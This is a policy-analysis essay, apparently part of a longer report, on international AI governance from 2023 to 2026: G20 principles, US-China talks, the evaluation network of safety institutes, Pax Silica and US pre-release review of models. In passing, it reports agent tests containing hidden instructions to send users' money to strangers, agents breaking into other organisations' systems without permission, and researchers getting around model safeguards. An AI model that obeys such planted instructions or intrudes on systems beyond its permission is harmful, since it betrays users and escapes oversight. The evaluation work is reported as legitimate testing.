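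The US Commerce Department and the White House science office hosted the G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026). The ministers endorsed an American proposal, the Carolina Principles. According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the non-binding principles call on governments to regulate sector by sector, avoid new regulatory bodies for AI and consider the downsides of delaying a useful product. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that every G20 member had agreed, including China and Russia.

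The European Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, supported innovation but warned of attacks by uncontrolled models and asked for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also spoke of a need for international standards and oversight. These two companies seem to have been willing to go further than the text on this point.

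The G20 text fits the third view better than the second when judged by whose conduct it would change. The United States was already following the principles, while the EU and Canada endorsed a position they had resisted. But they probably gave up very little in practice. Under the wording quoted in MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*, governments should use existing approaches "where appropriate" and may introduce new regulation where those approaches fall short, so the EU can say that its AI Act fills such a gap. China also signed, apparently without having to abandon its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had agreed to found a few weeks earlier.

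The G20's leaders have not yet formally adopted the principles. They are due to meet at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The United States has also used its position as host to choose the guests. It has excluded South Africa, a full member, and did not invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank, according to *САЩ не поканиха Украйна на Г-20*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега.

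### What the verbs commit governments to

The table lists only governments' duties, taken from the statements so far and one agreement between the United States and China. The last column is a judgement, and in several cases nobody outside the talks can know whether it is correct.

| Text | Typical verbs | Dated or measurable duty | Least willing party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Affirm, resolve, encourage | Meet again in 2024 | Unclear |
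| G7 Hiroshima, 2023 | Call on | Ministers to complete a policy framework by the end of 2023 | Unclear |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | Recognise, support, intend | None | Unclear |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Recognise, intend | Proposals on severe risks before the Paris summit | China |
| Paris, 2025 | Note, will keep addressing | None on safety | United States |
| G7 in Canada, 2025 | Will, mostly about adoption | None on safety | Probably the United States, but not alone |
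| New Delhi, 2026 | Recognise, take note | None on safety | Probably the United States |
| G7 in France, 2026 | Call for | Joint action against AI-generated child abuse material | Probably the United States on frontier models |
| G20 ministers, 2026 | Should | Submit the principles to leaders in December | United States |
| United States and China, September 2026 | Agree to establish | Hold the next exchange by November | Unclear |

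A firmly worded promise can still require little. "Will keep addressing" sounds firmer than "intend", but a government can fulfil it by carrying on as before. The promise by ministers in Seoul used softer language but was more demanding, because it called for proposals by a certain date and could therefore be checked. Most of the other dated duties are to hold another meeting or write another document. None of these texts obliges a government to test a particular model, share the results or stop a release.

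The dominant member was probably the least willing one in most of the texts from 2025 onwards. But before then, the Biden administration led much of the work, while China stayed out of the testing agreement at Bletchley and did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. Underdal's law is easier to believe for the later period, when the least willing member was also the one the others most wanted to keep.

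### The United States and China in 2026

Talks between the United States and China have a different structure, because neither country can easily make the other sign an agreement. Their computing power is unequal. Tanner and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. But each can do the other serious harm, and a two-party agreement needs both, so Underdal's law should apply fully here.

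American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. The Asia Society noted that Washington had so far issued no parallel statement.

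The September summit in Washington produced more in writing. The White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and an agreement to establish a channel for communicating about incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same for the Chinese side. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

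Even so, the two accounts differed over the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The ministry continued to write "artificial intelligence". The disagreement is harmless, but it shows why one side's description of a private conversation is weak evidence of what the other side accepted.

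The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced bigger claims but less text. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. The article is poor evidence that they used that exact phrase. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that Trump himself spoke of "joint guardrails" to reporters and of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" in an interview. On the day of the meeting, he had told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

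In China's account of the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The account does not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). CNA reported that week that the White House had not yet published its own account.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made the most concrete claim in a television interview the next day, when he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

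| Promise | Chinese text | US text | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI, May | Yes | Not at first | |
| Dialogue on AI, September | Yes | Yes | |
| Channel for incidents, September | Yes | Yes | |
| Keeping AI under human control, November | Yes, as Xi's call | No account that week | |
| Humans in military decisions, November | No | No | Bessent |
| Joint guardrails, November | No specific mechanism | No account that week | Trump |

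Bessent described the military promise in two different ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major" actions and operations. The narrower version would leave out most uses of AI in war, such as a drone choosing a single target. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers both an officer who approves an attack once in the morning and one who approves every strike.

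The narrow version of the promise probably changes little, because neither country was likely to let a machine start a major operation by itself. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required commanders to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons, although Trump ordered an update in June 2026. The promise might still be useful if it gave commanders a reason to refuse a faster but less supervised system, but they would need a written text for that.

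### Whether the incident channel works

In September the two governments agreed to establish the channel for AI incidents, but there is no public sign that it is operating. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, establishing a direct channel was still one of Bessent's aims for the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. No announcement of a working channel followed.

*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who named two practical matters the governments would have to settle first. They need to define an incident, which could be anything from a stolen model to a market crash, and decide who will handle communication on each side. A narrow definition might exclude the case that matters most, in which one country's AI agent breaks into the other's infrastructure and the first country's government has to explain that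 it did not order an attack.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a useful comparison. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963, with an annex that specified the cable route, the backup radio link and the equipment at each end. The line was working about ten weeks later, roughly the time that has passed since the September summit. But governments don't always answer such lines. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

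The delay may be due more to organisation than to reluctance. The Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution that can both evaluate frontier models and speak with authority. In the United States, the officials who know how to test models can't decide on their release, while the agencies with more power know less about the models. China has a similar split. If so, a summit can create a channel that nobody is able to run. Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has made things worse. Guo thinks Chinese officials see a fight within the American government and don't know whom to talk to.

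This matters for Underdal's law, which attributes weak agreements to weak preferences, because two governments that both wanted a working incident channel could still fail to build one for lack of staff. Such a channel should also be among the easier things to agree on, since each side benefits when the other understands what is happening. Resisting the temptation to keep quiet about an embarrassing incident is harder, and the September texts do not address that problem.

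### Texts that went beyond the minimum

The strongest counter-evidence comes from the first year. Governments went from a general declaration at Bletchley, to an agreement among a smaller group on testing, to a promise in Seoul, with a deadline, to work on proposals for severe risks. They also founded institutes that could do some of the work, and the United States convened a network of them in November 2024. This looks like how the ozone treaties gradually deepened. But the Paris text omitted the promised proposals, and the United States and Britain both took "safety" out of their institutes' names. Governments had added money and trade restrictions to the ozone treaties before enthusiasm could fade, but they had added neither to their AI commitments.

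In the Lima statement, China accepted a commitment it had earlier held back from, apparently without compensation. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match the commitment by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. China did not do so then, but Xi joined Biden in a similar statement six months later. However, nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether China had ever planned to give a machine the decision to use nuclear weapons.

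The United States has also changed its position. In Paris it refused a mild text that 60 others accepted, but nineteen months later it committed in writing to setting up an incident channel with China, its main rival. The other governments probably didn't cause this. In the meantime, AI agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government portal, which gave Washington its own reasons to want a way to reach Beijing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, says Trump's confidence in the American lead also gives him more room to approve such talks. Underdal's law doesn't cover accidents that make the least willing member more willing, though they may be the most likely way for these texts to become stronger.

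The record so far supports a modest version of the law. Governments have rarely accepted burdensome duties in these texts, and the few duties with dates mostly concern further talks. The record gives much weaker support to the stronger claim that one reluctant member held back an otherwise ambitious group. The Paris signatories did not do more without the United States, and several G7 members had lost interest in strict rules for their own reasons.

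### What evidence would settle the question

Final texts can't show who gave way, because readers can't tell whether a missing clause was removed or never proposed. Successive drafts that named the government behind each change would be the most useful evidence. The Council of Europe came close to providing this for its AI convention. In December 2023 it published a draft with alternative versions of the clause on private companies, a clause the United States wanted to narrow. Readers could compare these versions with the final treaty, which lets each government choose how to deal with companies. The AI summits and the G7 have published nothing similar.

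Such a record would help distinguish the three views, which lead to different predictions. If the least willing member sets the terms, demanding clauses should disappear one by one until the last objector is satisfied. If the dominant member writes the rules for itself, its own clauses should appear early and remain despite the others' objections. If the dominant member makes agreement possible, it should offer something or accept a burden before the others change their positions. Budgets and draft laws from before the talks would help show whether the members committed to anything new.

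A single text could go beyond the minimum if it were specific. Suppose the United States and China published a list of incidents, named the office responsible on each side and promised to report any listed incident to the other within 24 hours. Each would then have a duty that could embarrass it, and outsiders who later learned of an incident could ask whether it had been reported.

The Miami summit offers a smaller test, because the leaders' declaration can be compared with the ministers' public principles from September. Officials are due to hold their last talks on the declaration on 11 and 12 December, according to a Russian news report, *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20* (Осколкова, 2026). If the leaders add the international coordination on dangerous models that Virkkunen asked for, the host will have accepted something it set out to avoid. If they adopt the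 principles unchanged, it will still be unclear whether the Europeans and Canadians tried to add that coordination and failed, or did not try.

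## What happens to a group when the United States changes course

A joint statement can outlast a change of government in a leading country because it takes little work to maintain. A group that does technical work needs staff, money and access to AI models, so a change of government can do it more harm. The clearest case so far is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024 with the United States as host and chair. Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, and two months later he took office with a very different view of AI safety.

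### A network with an American chair

The network consists of government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, described their plans in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024). The members planned to work on safety research, good testing practice and common ways of interpreting test results, and to involve more countries. They did not commit to testing any particular model or to acting on what they found.

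Governments and charities promised more than $11 million, mainly for research on AI-generated images and other synthetic content. The United States promised $3.8 million of this, and South Korea promised nearly twice as much, at $1.8 million a year for four years. The American money was due to come from USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. The network's public announcements in 2026 concerned evaluation and did not mention synthetic content.

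### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did, based on the test reports.

| Exercise | Leaders | Subject | Recorded US role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B: academic knowledge, invented answers, languages | Joint leader; ran the language test |
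| Second, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan on languages; Britain on cybersecurity | Safeguards of two models in ten languages; cybersecurity | Comments on the cybersecurity analysis |
| Third, July 2025 | Singapore on leaks and fraud; Britain on cybersecurity | AI agents, in nine languages for leaks and fraud | None |

The pilot was mostly a rehearsal. The testers found that small differences in method could affect a model's score, and that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

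The second exercise used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test whether safeguards worked equally well in different languages. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. An AI model graded the answers, and the people who checked its grades disagreed with it more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on this exercise, does not list the United States as a participant.

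The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks on leaks and fraud. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The best results in the earlier tests of ordinary conversation were about 99%.

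These figures exaggerate the danger somewhat, because they also count an agent as failing if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use its tools. Each model attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each. The more useful finding is probably that AI graders disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient.

The third exercise was the most ambitious, and the members completed it six months into Trump's term with no recorded American help. Singapore and Britain could evidently lead this kind of work themselves. This fits Keohane's argument that cooperation can outlast a leader's interest, although six months is a short time.

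The new leaders also kept most of the control. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring rules. Canada is wealthy, yet the records don't show it running a model in any of the exercises either, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain who did what. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records can't show whether these members chose their roles.

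In November 2026 they still counted only three published exercises, but the work has continued on a smaller scale. In June 2026 the Singaporean and South Korean institutes published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which follows up the third exercise with 12 routine office and web tasks.

### Who dropped the word "safety"

The American government was avoiding the term "AI safety" by then. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, reports in *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* that NIST told partner scientists in March 2025 to remove the term from the skills it expected of them. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. CAISI hosted the network in San Diego that December. The members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation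 and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

This sequence suggests American pressure, but no public document records an American demand. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) quotes a draft document that called the change a "re-focus". Neither source mentions an American request.

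There are other possible explanations for the new name. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, and the EU's AI Office never used either word. But the Singaporean and Canadian bodies are still called safety institutes, so at least some members still liked the term. American preferences were probably an important reason for the change, since the US government was deleting the word "safety" elsewhere. It is much less clear whether Washington asked for the new name or the other members offered it to keep the United States in the group.

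### The guidance of 2026

All ten members stayed and continued to meet. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state the purpose of a test beforehand, let others repeat it and consider different languages. They left open whether a test should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm. A safety body would normally want such a theory, but a customer comparing two products might not need one.

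In July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, the members of the network, now known as NAAIMES, completed their first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade. It advises them to avoid tests on which all strong models already score near the top, and to compare an AI grader's marks with human judgements on a sample, which the joint exercises had shown to be necessary.

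The members' guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which was one of the network's original priorities. The members may have left these out for practical rather than political reasons, since they expect new evaluators to begin with automated tests. They plan to give particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

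American influence is easier to document in the guidance, the network's main publication, than in the change of name. The United States no longer chaired the group, but the guidance builds most notably on NIST's draft document on the same subject. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. NIST had some reason to exaggerate, because it had to show a sceptical administration that the network was useful. Its draft may also have been the best text available. This looks like Krasner's case, in which everyone gains from a common method but the strongest member supplies it.

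The network's purpose probably changed less than its name. Its members had always run tests to improve methods, and none decided whether a company could release a model. The larger loss may be the work on severe risks that the members could have gone on to do together.

### Who gets to see new models

Washington can also affect the network's work through the companies. According to a Politico report relayed by the Armenian site mitk.am in *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026), the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to share new models with the British institute until American testers had confirmed that the models did not threaten American systems. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* (2026) also mentions reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest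 model from the institute.

Money cannot replace that access. The British institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Adan and colleagues found a similar problem in twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. Teams that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing power or models never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to repeat a test. Still, the British institute is in a similar position, because it can design a good test and then have no model to run it on.

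### Pax Silica, a group on American terms

About a week after the San Diego meeting, the United States launched a group of its own design. On 12 December 2025, it signed the Pax Silica declaration with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The group is meant to secure the AI supply chain, including minerals, energy and chips. Its founders' text, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, refers to Trump's call for the United States to lead "a new era of international economic diplomacy".

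Pax Silica grew quickly. It had 24 members by late June 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The EU had just joined, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) lists new opportunities for European business among the benefits. At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate declaration that favoured pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, as summarised in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

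Members can expect some practical benefits. The United States promised $50 million for Pax Pass, a system that checks trusted shipments in advance so they move faster through Panama. It also announced a training programme in advanced manufacturing with Stanford University. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, called the group "not another international bureaucracy", according to NewsX's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods* (2026). Faster shipping and training are examples of Olson's selective incentives, and the safety institutes have little like them to offer.

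But membership does not guarantee access to American models. In the month of that summit, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including people in allied countries, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The restriction was brief, but *Andy Burnham's AI Question* (Manthorpe, 2026) describes "a major panic" among people who think about AI policy outside the United States.

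The next text came on 15 November 2026, when the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The full version is in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories agreed that they should protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, defined both broadly, and resolved to establish working groups. Five proposed groups would deal with:

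- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains
- the security and resilience of AI

Very little of this concerns the safety of models. The signatories mentioned the misuse of sensitive technologies, and the group on security and resilience might take up dangerous models. But the signatories did not promise to test models, report incidents or keep AI under human control. Helberg had said in June that the United States saw the dangers of AI mainly as threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity.

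The declaration also sets no deadlines, although the United States was the most enthusiastic party and had money to spend. Informal groups can therefore produce shallow texts even when their dominant member is keen. Fewer than half of the members signed, and none of the signatories was from the EU. The guest list may explain this, since the signing took place at a retreat for founders, or some members may have wanted to protect their trade with China.

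China objected the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological divisions and closed, exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026). The State Department had said at the founding that Pax Silica wasn't meant to isolate any country, but the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as a coalition to compete with China, which seems accurate. Like CoCom, a supply-chain group can function without the rival it targets, but limits on dangerous models would need China to take part.

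### Attempts to lead without Washington

Other governments have meanwhile tried to put safety back on the agenda. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not endorse it.

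The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

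These requests go well beyond the Paris and New Delhi statements, so some governments will endorse stronger language when they don't need American consent. They also gave up fairly little by doing so. Much of the work would fall to companies, most of them American or Chinese, and the signatories set no thresholds and accepted no binding duties. American preferences also affected the proposal. Stubb would like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left other forms open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of its link to the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman* (2026) interprets this concern as a reference to Trump.

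Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates supported this call in September and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. They apparently see no conflict between working with the United States on supply chains and working with other governments on safety.

Britain was more cautious. According to a Politico report relayed by mitk.am, an unnamed person familiar with the government's thinking said it feared formal agreements could alienate the White House. On 30 November, however, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December, and Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on the compact in Manchester in November 2027.

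*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is used for good purposes and kept from people who would misuse it.

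The guardrails on reporting and independent checks could become specific duties, with deadlines for reports and rules on access. The other two guardrails are closer to aims, and no government can yet guarantee that advanced AI will do what people want.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the British institute, which is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit. The offer gives smaller countries a reason to join, because they could use British tests and staff instead of developing their own. It also gives Britain influence over what those countries measure, just as Singapore's scoring rules gave it influence over what the joint tests measured.

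Trump had rejected outside controls well before Burnham spoke. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", ABC News reports. The G20 normally decides by consensus, so he could stop the compact from becoming a G20 text. Its members have also just endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles, which advise against new regulators for AI. But those principles also favour closer collaboration between government and industry in vetting new technology, according to Business Standard. Burnham could present independent checks by existing institutes as a form of that collaboration.

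British officials seem to expect a long negotiation. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of another Politico report, quotes a senior figure who compares the plan to a "coalition of the willing". The article suggests Burnham will probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead. Few people know what form the compact will take, and the report says Burnham will need approval from the United States and China.

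### What middle powers could contribute

"Middle powers" are countries such as Britain, Canada and South Korea, with considerable wealth and expertise but far less AI capacity than the United States or China. They could combine their strengths in several ways. The British think tank Chatham House argues in *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) that Britain should pool resources with other countries instead of trying to be self-sufficient. It says that dozens of governments have similar needs in public-service technology, and that the AI Security Institute gives Britain a standing "that capital cannot buy". A coalition could also concentrate on testing and share standards and evaluators, as the Finnish and Norwegian call proposes. The most ambitious option would be to build a frontier model together, perhaps in a public laboratory like CERN, the European centre for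 particle physics.

The main objection is that these countries lack the models and chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a few American and Chinese companies dominate advanced AI, and that nobody knows on what terms Britain will have access to it. Industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the United States, and some British data centres may wait fifteen years for a grid connection. The United Nations panel estimates that all countries other than the United States and China together have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

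This is a serious problem for a joint frontier model, which would take years to build and might still be behind when it was finished. It matters less for testing, which mainly requires staff and access. Middle powers could make access for evaluators a condition of selling to their governments. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, supported the September call, so the signatories also have some influence over chip supplies. But using it would be risky because the United States could respond by cutting off access to models, as it briefly did in June.

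The companies could help by voluntarily giving evaluators access, but their leaders have also sought US leadership. Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition at the G7 in June 2026, with Canada's support, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). A company that needs American chips, permits and contracts takes a risk by working with a coalition that Washington opposes.

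### Decline, a new purpose or a new leader

The network of institutes continued. Britain took over its coordination, Singapore did much of the testing, and its public work moved towards general methods of measurement. A group can therefore survive its sponsor's loss of interest if its members can share the work. But publishing guidance and running modest tests takes few resources, and the network has not had to survive a dispute over anything that requires far more.

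The other members also didn't use the opportunity to go much further within the network. One likely reason is that the United States stayed. Members that wanted stronger language found it easier to sign a separate call than to argue with CAISI over every document. A dominant member that stays without much enthusiasm may limit a group more than one that leaves, although the weak Paris statement shows that its absence doesn't make the others ambitious.

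Pax Silica has always had a committed leader, so it can't yet show what happens when a leader loses interest. Its members might keep the shipping system and working groups if they found them profitable. If they joined mainly to please Washington, they would probably gradually leave under a president who cared less about the project.

Correspondence from before the San Diego meeting could show who proposed the network's new name, and several members have freedom-of-information laws that someone could use to request it. A fourth joint test would also be informative, especially if the institutes examined an unreleased American model and published their findings without waiting for Washington's approval. That would show whether the new leaders can do the most sensitive work in addition to the routine work.

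The Manchester Compact could show whether the other governments want demanding rules. If the United States objects, Burnham can weaken the text until Trump accepts it or take a stronger version to a smaller group. If that group agreed to independent tests and fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, after the same governments had failed to get them into a G20 text, American reluctance would be the most likely reason for the earlier failure. If they again signed only general principles, they probably did not want demanding rules themselves.

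## The White House Accord of September 2026

The US government has more power over American AI companies than over other governments, because it can investigate the companies, delay their products and cut them off from contracts. Between March and September 2026 it used each of these powers against at least one of the six companies that signed the White House accord. The accord is voluntary, but the companies needed the government's goodwill when they signed it.

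### Voluntary reviews and compulsory delays

In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order inviting developers to show new models to the government before release. Trump called off the signing on 21 May because he feared it could reduce America's lead over China, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). On 2 June he signed a milder version that cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the signing as a victory for three senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, over AI adviser David Sacks, who had tried to stop the order.

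Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials use a classified benchmark to measure how good a model is at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow or if the review is too short.

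Ten days later, the government used a licence requirement to stop a release. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Amazon's chief executive told Bessent. On 12 June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that the company needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

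Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The legal basis was also doubtful, because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server doesn't take the software out of the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued the government over the restriction. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. Rasser notes that some people would call the June order retaliation, but he criticizes the government for having no trusted procedure for checking Amazon's claim.

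Later in June, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, reportedly in part because officials needed time to finish building their own system of tests. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Sam Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" in the meantime. Hashim calls the arrangement a licensing regime in practice and welcomes it despite the lack of defined standards.

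Officials completed the review framework by 1 August, as the order required, but had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what this leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments.

A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review therefore knew that the government had recently kept two leading companies' models off the market. But these delays also hurt the government. Hashim mentions reports that the NSA lost access during the dispute to Mythos, which its analysts had been testing. This harm makes the government's threats less convincing, as with Olson's leader.

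### The lunch on 29 September

By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some company leaders were calling for a slowdown, but Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's.

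Zuckerberg's draft suited both the companies and Trump. Six executives signed it alongside the president: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Zuckerberg. Besides Bezos and Nadella, those who attended the lunch without signing included Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times.

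The signatories described the result differently. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei stressed that it was only a start, while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The four layers

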